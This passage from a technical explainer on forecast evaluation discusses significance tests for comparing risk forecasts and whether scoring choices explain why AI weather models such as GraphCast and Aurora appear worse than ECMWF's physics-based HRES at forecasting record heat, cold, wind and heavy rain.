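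On the stock indices, the bootstrap-$t$ test reduced the less cautious model's share of significant wins from 73% to 51% at the 97.5% level and from 80% to 60% at the 99% level. At the 99% level, results on the other days still contradicted 14.2% of that model's wins, compared with 6.3% for the more cautious model. Bauer is more sceptical of bootstrap methods because many short samples do not represent the process that produced them. For example, resampling can't add a crash to a test period that had none.

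For a stronger guarantee, Coelho proposes a confidence sequence, a range for the average score difference that the evaluator updates after every case. There is at least a 95% chance that the range contains the true average at all times, so the evaluator can check it daily and stop as soon as it excludes zero. Repeatedly checking an ordinary test would produce too many false findings.

For each candidate value of the average score difference, the method has an imaginary gambler bet that the true average is higher, and a penalty for fluctuations in the score differences reduces the gambler's winnings. A second gambler bets that the true average is lower. If the candidate is correct, neither gambler is likely ever to become rich, so the evaluator rejects any candidate that makes one of them rich. The method needs no assumption about the distribution of outcomes, because the two intervals limit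 how large each day's score difference can be. Expected shortfall has no such limit, so the evaluator can use only the one-sided version, which can show that the less cautious model is worse.

The confidence sequence's guarantee reduces its power. In the simulations, it needed about two to three times as many cases as the Diebold–Mariano test to have the same power. In the 250-day stock windows, it never gave a conclusive result. Over the full period, for 48% of model pairs, it showed at the 97.5% level that the less cautious model was worse on the days when it was less cautious.

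The confidence sequence's significant results were very reliable, however. Coelho also compared six methods for producing prediction intervals on seven datasets, including electricity prices and road traffic, and checked whether significant results from the first half of each record held in the second half. All 149 from the confidence sequence did. For the Diebold–Mariano test, the share that held fell from 100% for 80% intervals to 90% for 99% intervals. But for the 99% intervals, the confidence sequence produced only 15 significant results, compared with 49 from the Diebold–Mariano test.

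Longer records help both methods. Bauer concludes that comparisons at extreme levels need several years of data, but markets may change so much over those years that the early data are of little relevance to the present. Evaluators can also choose a less extreme level. With 1,000 days of data, the test identified the correct value-at-risk forecast as better in 41.5% of simulations at the 10% level, compared with 5.4% at the 1% level. Using a less extreme level is helpful if the same model produces the forecasts at both levels, but a model that is right about ordinary bad days can still be wrong about crashes.

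A longer record does not help if the score differences have infinite variance, a separate problem that Frederiksen and colleagues studied. They compared risk forecasts for emerging-market exchange rates, where the variance appeared infinite. A standard Diebold–Mariano test would have indicated that one volatility model beat each of nine competitors. When they took critical values from subsamples instead, the test no longer showed that any of the more sophisticated models beat simple forecasts based on a rolling window of past returns.

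## Are AI weather models worse at forecasting records, or does the scoring make them look worse?

The scoring explains much of the gap between AI and physics-based models, but probably not all of it. In studies published between 2024 and 2026, a leading physics-based model beat AI models at forecasting records when researchers scored only the records that occurred. When the scores also counted days without a record, AI models often did as well or better, and the newest ones clearly beat a physics-based ensemble on record heat in 2022. But the physics-based model also did well in some checks where selection by outcome cannot explain the result.

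A physics-based model uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how the atmosphere will change. An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere usually follows another. The physics-based model in most of these studies is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). HRES is a single run on a grid with about 9 km spacing.

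### The records of 2020

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with three AI models: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and Fuxi from a team in Shanghai. They took their records from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather also used to train the AI models. A heat record was a temperature above every ERA5 value for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They defined cold and wind records the same way.

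Over land outside Antarctica, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. They counted each grid cell and each 12-hourly time separately, so one heatwave could produce thousands of records. Even so, only about one case in 1,100 was a heat record.

Over all cases, GraphCast and Fuxi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the weather it describes). All three AI models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times. On the records alone, HRES had the smallest errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead and shrank beyond five days. The pattern was the same for 2018.

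The work first appeared in August 2025 as the preprint *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025). When the journal version came out in April 2026, Tandon (2026) reported it as showing that AI models cannot forecast record-breaking weather as well as traditional ones, in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, called it a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti, who was not involved, pointed out that the three AI models were from an older generation.

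Zhang and colleagues think the AI models have trouble going beyond their training data. They found that the more a new heat record exceeded the old one, the more the models underpredicted it, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the highest value in the training data. But a growing shortfall alone does not show that there is a cap. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, even the perfect forecast, which has no cap, has an average shortfall that grows linearly with the outcome.

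The contrast with HRES is harder to dismiss, because HRES's errors grew much less with the margin and hardly at all for cold records. An evaluator could test for a cap directly by sorting the cases by forecast. If GraphCast has a cap, outcomes should be higher than its forecasts on average when it predicts temperatures close to the record.

### What the extra checks can establish

Zhang and colleagues knew about the forecaster's dilemma. They warn against judging forecasts only by their error on records, and they report several other results.

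One is the error over all cases, which was similar for all the models. They take this as a sign that none was artificially exaggerating extremes. Similar errors rule out a forecaster as bold as the extremist, but not one that exaggerates slightly, because a small exaggeration would barely change the overall error.

Another check was limited to cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast forecast a record, and HRES again had smaller errors. This selection uses only information available when the forecasts were issued, and it keeps the false alarms that the two models shared. But it drops every false alarm that only HRES raised and every record that either model missed, so it shows only which model is closer when both predict a record. The result still counts somewhat in HRES's favor, because random variation in a single run should put HRES at a disadvantage on days chosen for high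 forecasts. The check covered only one AI model and far fewer cases than the main comparison.

The most informative check is a set of precision–recall curves. Precision is the share of predicted records that occurred, and recall is the share of observed records that the model predicted. To draw each curve, Zhang and colleagues shifted every forecast by a multiple of the forecasts' local standard deviation, from −1.5 to 1.5, and recalculated precision and recall for each multiple. These shifts can correct for a model that always forecasts somewhat too low. At the same recall, HRES had higher precision than GraphCast for all three types of record and at all lead times. It also did better than Pangu-Weather and Fuxi.

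These curves count false alarms as well as misses, so the forecaster's dilemma can't explain the result. However, in the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues checked the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against its own analysis, ECMWF's estimate of the weather at the start of each HRES run. The analysis has a finer grid than ERA5 and contained 338,235 wind records in 2020, over six times as many as ERA5, and 109,155 cold records, over three times as many. High precision is easier to achieve when events are more frequent. Even random warnings of wind records would have been six times as precise against the HRES analysis as against ERA5. For heat, the two counts were nearly equal (170,136 and 162,751), so the heat curves give a fairer comparison.

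Using two versions of the truth also affects the measured errors on records. Zhang and colleagues selected cases in which ERA5 had a record, and ERA5 sometimes reaches a record partly because of its own errors. They scored the AI models against those ERA5 values but scored HRES against its own analysis, which did not need to show a record and was slightly less extreme on average for heat and cold. HRES therefore had somewhat easier targets.

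To deal with this, they ran a second comparison with "operational" versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, which start from the HRES analysis. They used the same analysis to find the records and score every model. HRES still had smaller errors on the records, so different targets can't fully explain its advantage.

### The same selection, the opposite result

Olivetti and Messori (2024), in *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?*, also selected cases by outcome but found better results for AI. They compared 2020 forecasts from HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, scoring all three against ERA5 on a coarse 1.5° grid. On the hottest, coldest and windiest 5% of cases worldwide, GraphCast had significantly smaller errors than HRES at most lead times. Pangu-Weather was closer to HRES. It was better for heat one to three days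 ahead but worse for heat and wind at long lead times.

Selecting observed extremes should favour HRES, but GraphCast still won. One likely reason is that the worldwide comparison pooled all places and seasons before taking the top 5%. The hottest 5% of temperatures on Earth come mostly from places and seasons that are always hot, and the coldest often come from Antarctica, so anyone could have predicted that many of these cases would be in the sample. Selecting them is therefore close to selecting a region and a season, which doesn't create the bias.

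A monthly record is much more surprising because its threshold already accounts for place and season. Olivetti and Messori's results fit this explanation. When they chose the top 5% separately at each location, the models performed more similarly and fewer differences were significant. HRES often forecast wind better in densely populated areas, including parts of the United States and China, but most of these differences were not significant.

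The choice of data to score the forecasts against may also have helped GraphCast. Its developers trained it mainly on ERA5, and a coarse grid removes some of the local detail that HRES can resolve. Olivetti and Messori found that the AI models did best relative to HRES at short lead times, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found them furthest behind HRES at those lead times.

Olivetti and Messori acknowledge that errors on selected extremes are not a proper or consistent measure. They also compared the overall distributions of forecasts and outcomes, and found that the AI models predicted too few very hot and very windy cases. HRES came closest to the observed distribution. In five-day forecasts for North America, the AI models' highest temperatures were about 2 °C too low.

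### A mean and a single run

AI models trained to minimize squared error predict fewer extremes because this training favors the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose half of the past days that looked like today were followed by an afternoon of 38 °C and half by one of 30 °C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 34 °C, even though none of those afternoons was 34 °C. A physics-based run simulates one possible future, so it forecasts either 38 °C or 30 °C. If the local record is 36 °C, even a perfect AI model of this kind never predicts a record on such days, while a perfect physics-based model predicts one half the time.

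Wessel and colleagues argue that comparing the two confuses the type of forecast with its quality. They add that such AI models smooth extremes because of their training target, and that this isn't a defect.

This explains why HRES predicts more records, but not why it has smaller errors on them. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, an AI model with unlimited training data would forecast the signal $\mu$. A perfect physics-based run would forecast $\mu+\varepsilon'$, where $\varepsilon'$ has the same distribution as the real noise, with variance $\sigma^2$, but is independent of it. On cases above a threshold $t$, the run's expected squared error is

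$$E[(\mu+\varepsilon'-Y)^2\mid Y>t]$$
$$=E[(\mu-Y)^2\mid Y>t]+\sigma^2 .$$

The run's own noise adds $\sigma^2$ even on the selected cases, because it is independent of the real noise. The table gives expected results for a noise share of two thirds and extremes above 1.64.

| | Forecast of the mean | Single perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, all cases | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Squared error, extremes only | 2.17 | 2.84 |
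| Extremes missed | 97% | 84% |
| Predicted extremes that did not occur | 42% | 84% |
| Predicted extremes per observed extreme | 0.04 | 1.00 |

The single run misses fewer extremes and raises more false alarms than the mean, as HRES does compared with the AI models. But the single run's squared error on the extremes is larger than the mean's, while HRES's is smaller than the AI models'. Zhang and colleagues also found HRES furthest ahead in forecasts for the next day or two, when noise is small and a single run should be almost the same as the mean. Something else must therefore explain HRES's lead. HRES might have better information, exaggerate extremes or resemble the data used as the truth, or the AI models might fall short of the true mean.

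Wessel and colleagues report a similar puzzle from 2022. In more than 80% of cases where a heat record occurred, HRES had forecast a higher temperature than the mean of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They attribute this to a single run not shrinking towards the mean. But if HRES were a random draw from a distribution centred on the ensemble mean, it would exceed that mean only about half the time, even on days with a record. The higher figure suggests HRES was systematically warmer than the ensemble on those days.

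### One year of records under several scores

Biegert and colleagues used the threshold-weighted potential CRPS, which recalibrates every model's forecasts before scoring them. For each model, variable and lead time, they scored about 20 million forecasts from 2020, using ERA5 as the truth for every model. GraphCast beat HRES at every lead time on monthly records of temperature, wind, air pressure and rainfall.

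They got broadly similar results when they used the HRES analysis as the truth. For the most extreme 1% of values, they also counted how often each model scored best across all locations, variables and lead times. Fuxi was best in 28.2% of cases, GraphCast in 26.3% and HRES in 19.3%.

This result does not directly contradict Zhang and colleagues, because recalibration removes each model's usual bias. Recalibration also corrects each location separately, whereas the precision–recall curves used one adjustment for the whole world. Being too cool in one valley and too warm in the next will therefore worsen an AI model's precision–recall curve but not its potential CRPS.

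*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* brought together researchers from both sides in October 2026. Its four authors include Tobias Biegert, Sebastian Lerch and Zhongwei Zhang, who led the study of the 2020 records. They compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer AI model, Aurora, on records over land in 2022. They started all four models from the HRES analysis and scored all four against it.

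The ranking depended on the score. When only observed records were scored, HRES generally had the smallest squared error at all lead times, as Zhang and colleagues had found. Under the threshold-weighted potential CRPS, HRES did best at short lead times but no longer consistently beat the AI models. Aurora and GraphCast did better than HRES on cold records at medium and long lead times, and Aurora was best on heat records ten days ahead. Under Taggart's version of the squared error, which counts every case, Aurora generally did best, and HRES did considerably worse than all the AI models at longer lead times.

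The table shows how often each model predicted records, over lead times from one to ten days. The last three columns give the frequency bias (predicted records divided by observed ones).

| Model | Heat records missed | Predicted heat records that did not occur | Frequency bias, heat | Frequency bias, cold | Frequency bias, wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
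| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES predicted 152, of which 53 were correct and 99 were false alarms. Aurora predicted 38, of which 27 were correct and 11 were false alarms. HRES therefore caught 26 more records but raised 88 more false alarms, more than three for each extra record. For cold and wind records, it raised about two extra false alarms for each extra record caught. Someone who warns only when a model predicts a record would do better with HRES if missing a heat record is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. But they could instead use Aurora and issue a warning when its forecast comes close to the record.

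HRES forecast record heat 1.52 times as often as it occurred (its frequency bias), which would have improved its score on observed heat records. It forecast about the right number of cold and wind records, so there is less reason to suspect that it exaggerated those.

False alarms made up 86% of HRES's penalty for heat records under Taggart's score, while misses made up 58% of Aurora's. The score penalises false alarms heavily and is consistent for the mean, which HRES is not designed to forecast. HRES's poor result under this score is therefore no better as an overall judgement of the model than its good result on observed records.

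### Similar information, different calibration

The study also split each model's average penalty under Taggart's score into parts:

$$\text{penalty}=\text{uncertainty}-\text{discrimination}$$
$$+\;\text{miscalibration}.$$

Uncertainty is the penalty for always forecasting the average outcome, and it is the same for all models. To find the other two parts, the evaluator recalibrates the forecasts by replacing each one with the average outcome that followed similar forecasts. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the constant average. Miscalibration is how much worse the original forecasts score than the recalibrated ones.

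Discrimination was similar for all the models, though consistently lowest for Pangu-Weather, so their forecasts contained about the same amount of information about coming records. The models differed mainly in miscalibration, that is, in how far a user could take their numbers at face value as forecasts of the mean. Miscalibration rose sharply with lead time for HRES and became much larger than for any AI model.

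A single run fails this test even if the physics is perfect. In the simulation with a noise share of two thirds, outcomes average only $r/3$ when a perfect run forecasts $r$, because a high forecast is often partly due to the run's own noise. The ordinary squared error is 1 − 0.33 + 0 = 0.67 for the forecast of the mean and 1 − 0.11 + 0.44 = 1.33 for the single run. Most of the difference comes from the last term, which measures miscalibration.

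The run's discrimination is also lower in the simulation, at 0.11 instead of 0.33, because its noise hides part of the signal. HRES's discrimination was about the same as the AI models', so it may have had extra information that made up for its noise. Using the analysis as the truth may also have helped HRES, because the analysis is closely tied to the HRES model. The study acknowledges this advantage, and notes that its confidence intervals treat forecast errors as independent across space and time, which probably makes them too narrow.

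### When both sides forecast probabilities

Comparing ensembles avoids the mismatch between a mean and a single run. Newer AI models also produce ensembles of forecasts, so an evaluator can compare their probabilities directly with those of a physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of heat over land during 2022 from two Google AI models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (an operational version of GenCast), with those from ECMWF's 50-member ensemble.

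Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 24% lower than the ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% lower. A standard statistical correction of the ensemble lowered its score by 14%. The AI models also had lower Brier scores and threshold-weighted CRPS than the uncorrected ensemble at every threshold and lead time tested. The differences were significant in Diebold–Mariano tests, even after a correction for the number of tests.

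The advantage varied by region. WeatherNext 2 reduced the Brier score for record heat by about 30% in Asia but by 9–12% in Australia and the southern extratropics, where WeatherGen's score was only 1–2% lower than the ensemble's.

Wessel and colleagues also counted how often a record was hotter than every member of the ensemble. This happened for 39–45% of records with ECMWF's ensemble, depending on the lead time, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. These figures use only observed records, so a forecast that predicts too many records can still do well on them. For example, only 9–16% of records were hotter than every member of the corrected ensemble, which is as good as the AI models. But it predicted about 1.4 times as many records as occurred, and its Brier score was worse than theirs.

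### Does a threshold fixed in advance avoid the problem?

Setting thresholds in advance does not by itself avoid the forecaster's dilemma. Wessel and colleagues give this as the reason their evaluation avoids it, since they set their thresholds using the climate of 1979 to 2017. But Zhang and colleagues took their thresholds from the same period, and their errors on records are still restricted scores. A newspaper that checks forecasts only after afternoons above 30 °C also faces the dilemma, even though its threshold is fixed.

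In this study, the Brier score and the threshold-weighted CRPS avoid the bias of selecting on outcomes because they count every case. Wessel and colleagues also use the same thresholds to calculate the average error on observed records alone, which is subject to that bias. They acknowledge that this error is not a proper measure and report it because other studies do.

Fixing the thresholds in advance is still good practice, because it stops an evaluator from adjusting the definition of an extreme after seeing the results. Olivetti and Messori instead took their thresholds from the 2020 data they were evaluating. But a threshold only defines the event, so the evaluator still has to score the forecasts on days when the event didn't happen.

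### Which record counts as real?

Even a proper score depends on which dataset the evaluator treats as the truth, and datasets differ more on records than on ordinary weather. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat by Wessel and colleagues' definition, and the HRES analysis contained 795,818. Only 317,268 cases appeared in both, about half of the ERA5 records and 40% of those in the HRES analysis.

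Part of the disagreement comes from the grids. ERA5's grid spacing is about 31 km, so it smooths out valleys, ridges and coastlines that the HRES analysis resolves at 9 km. If a valley is always warmer in the analysis than in ERA5, an ordinary hot day there can exceed the ERA5 record. That case partly tests whether a model has learned the difference between the two datasets. HRES has the same fine detail as its analysis, and GraphCast's developers adjusted its operational version to HRES data. Pangu-Weather's operational version had no such adjustment, which may be one reason it predicted so few records.

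The choice of truth also affected the probabilistic comparison. When Wessel and colleagues used the HRES analysis as the truth, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen clearly beat the physics-based ensemble. With ERA5 as the truth, the results were mixed, and the ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. For 2020, an older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, clearly beat the physics-based ensemble against ERA5 but was the worst model against the HRES analysis.

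Weather stations provide a more neutral test. Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts at 5,778 stations and compared each station with its own past temperatures, so differences between grids could not create false records. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 reduced the Brier score for records by 10% and WeatherGen reduced it by 7%. At three and a half days, the reductions were 19% and 16%. The AI models' advantage remained, but at three days it was less than half as large as in the comparison with the HRES analysis. The station data are not fully independent, because both ERA5 and the analysis use them.

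These results are the best evidence so far on record heat, but they cover one year and one variable, and ECMWF has increased the resolution of its ensemble since 2022. AI models may still have trouble going beyond their training data, but in these results any such trouble did not make their heat probabilities worse than those of the physics-based ensemble.

### Heavy rain

Rain is harder to evaluate because a forecast can predict the right storm in slightly the wrong place. Suppose a model predicts 40 mm at one location and none at the next, but the 40 mm falls at the second. The absolute errors add up to 80 mm. A model that predicts no rain at either location has a total error of only 40 mm, although its forecast would have been less useful to a meteorologist. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, and it favours smooth forecasts even when the evaluator counts every case.

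*Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* deals with the double penalty by treating the forecasts around each weather station as an ensemble. It compares a version of GraphCast that has a grid spacing of about 25 km to HRRR, a physics-based US model with a 3 km grid. The study uses six-hour rainfall totals from US stations from January 2022 to August 2024, and lead times of up to two days. It uses a block of 7 × 9 HRRR points to cover about the same area as one GraphCast grid point.

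The size of the area changed the ranking. For the heaviest 1% of rainfall amounts, GraphCast had the better threshold-weighted CRPS at all lead times when the study used one grid point from each model. With equal areas, HRRR was better only at short lead times. Over all rainfall amounts, HRRR was better at every lead time with equal areas. For the heaviest 0.1%, HRRR was significantly better only at six hours, and only with the larger of the two areas tested.

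HRRR has a larger ensemble than GraphCast over the same area. In the smaller area, GraphCast has only one value, which cannot express uncertainty, while HRRR has 63 values, which can. In the larger area, GraphCast has 9 values and HRRR has 567. This difference probably helps HRRR, because the study did not use the version of the score that corrects for ensemble size.

GraphCast predicted heavy rain much less often than it fell, so the study also corrected each model's typical errors before scoring it. For the heaviest 1%, HRRR was still ahead at six hours. From 24 hours onwards, GraphCast was slightly ahead with the larger area, but the difference was not significant. HRRR uses radar observations of current rain, which might explain its early lead, though the study did not test this.
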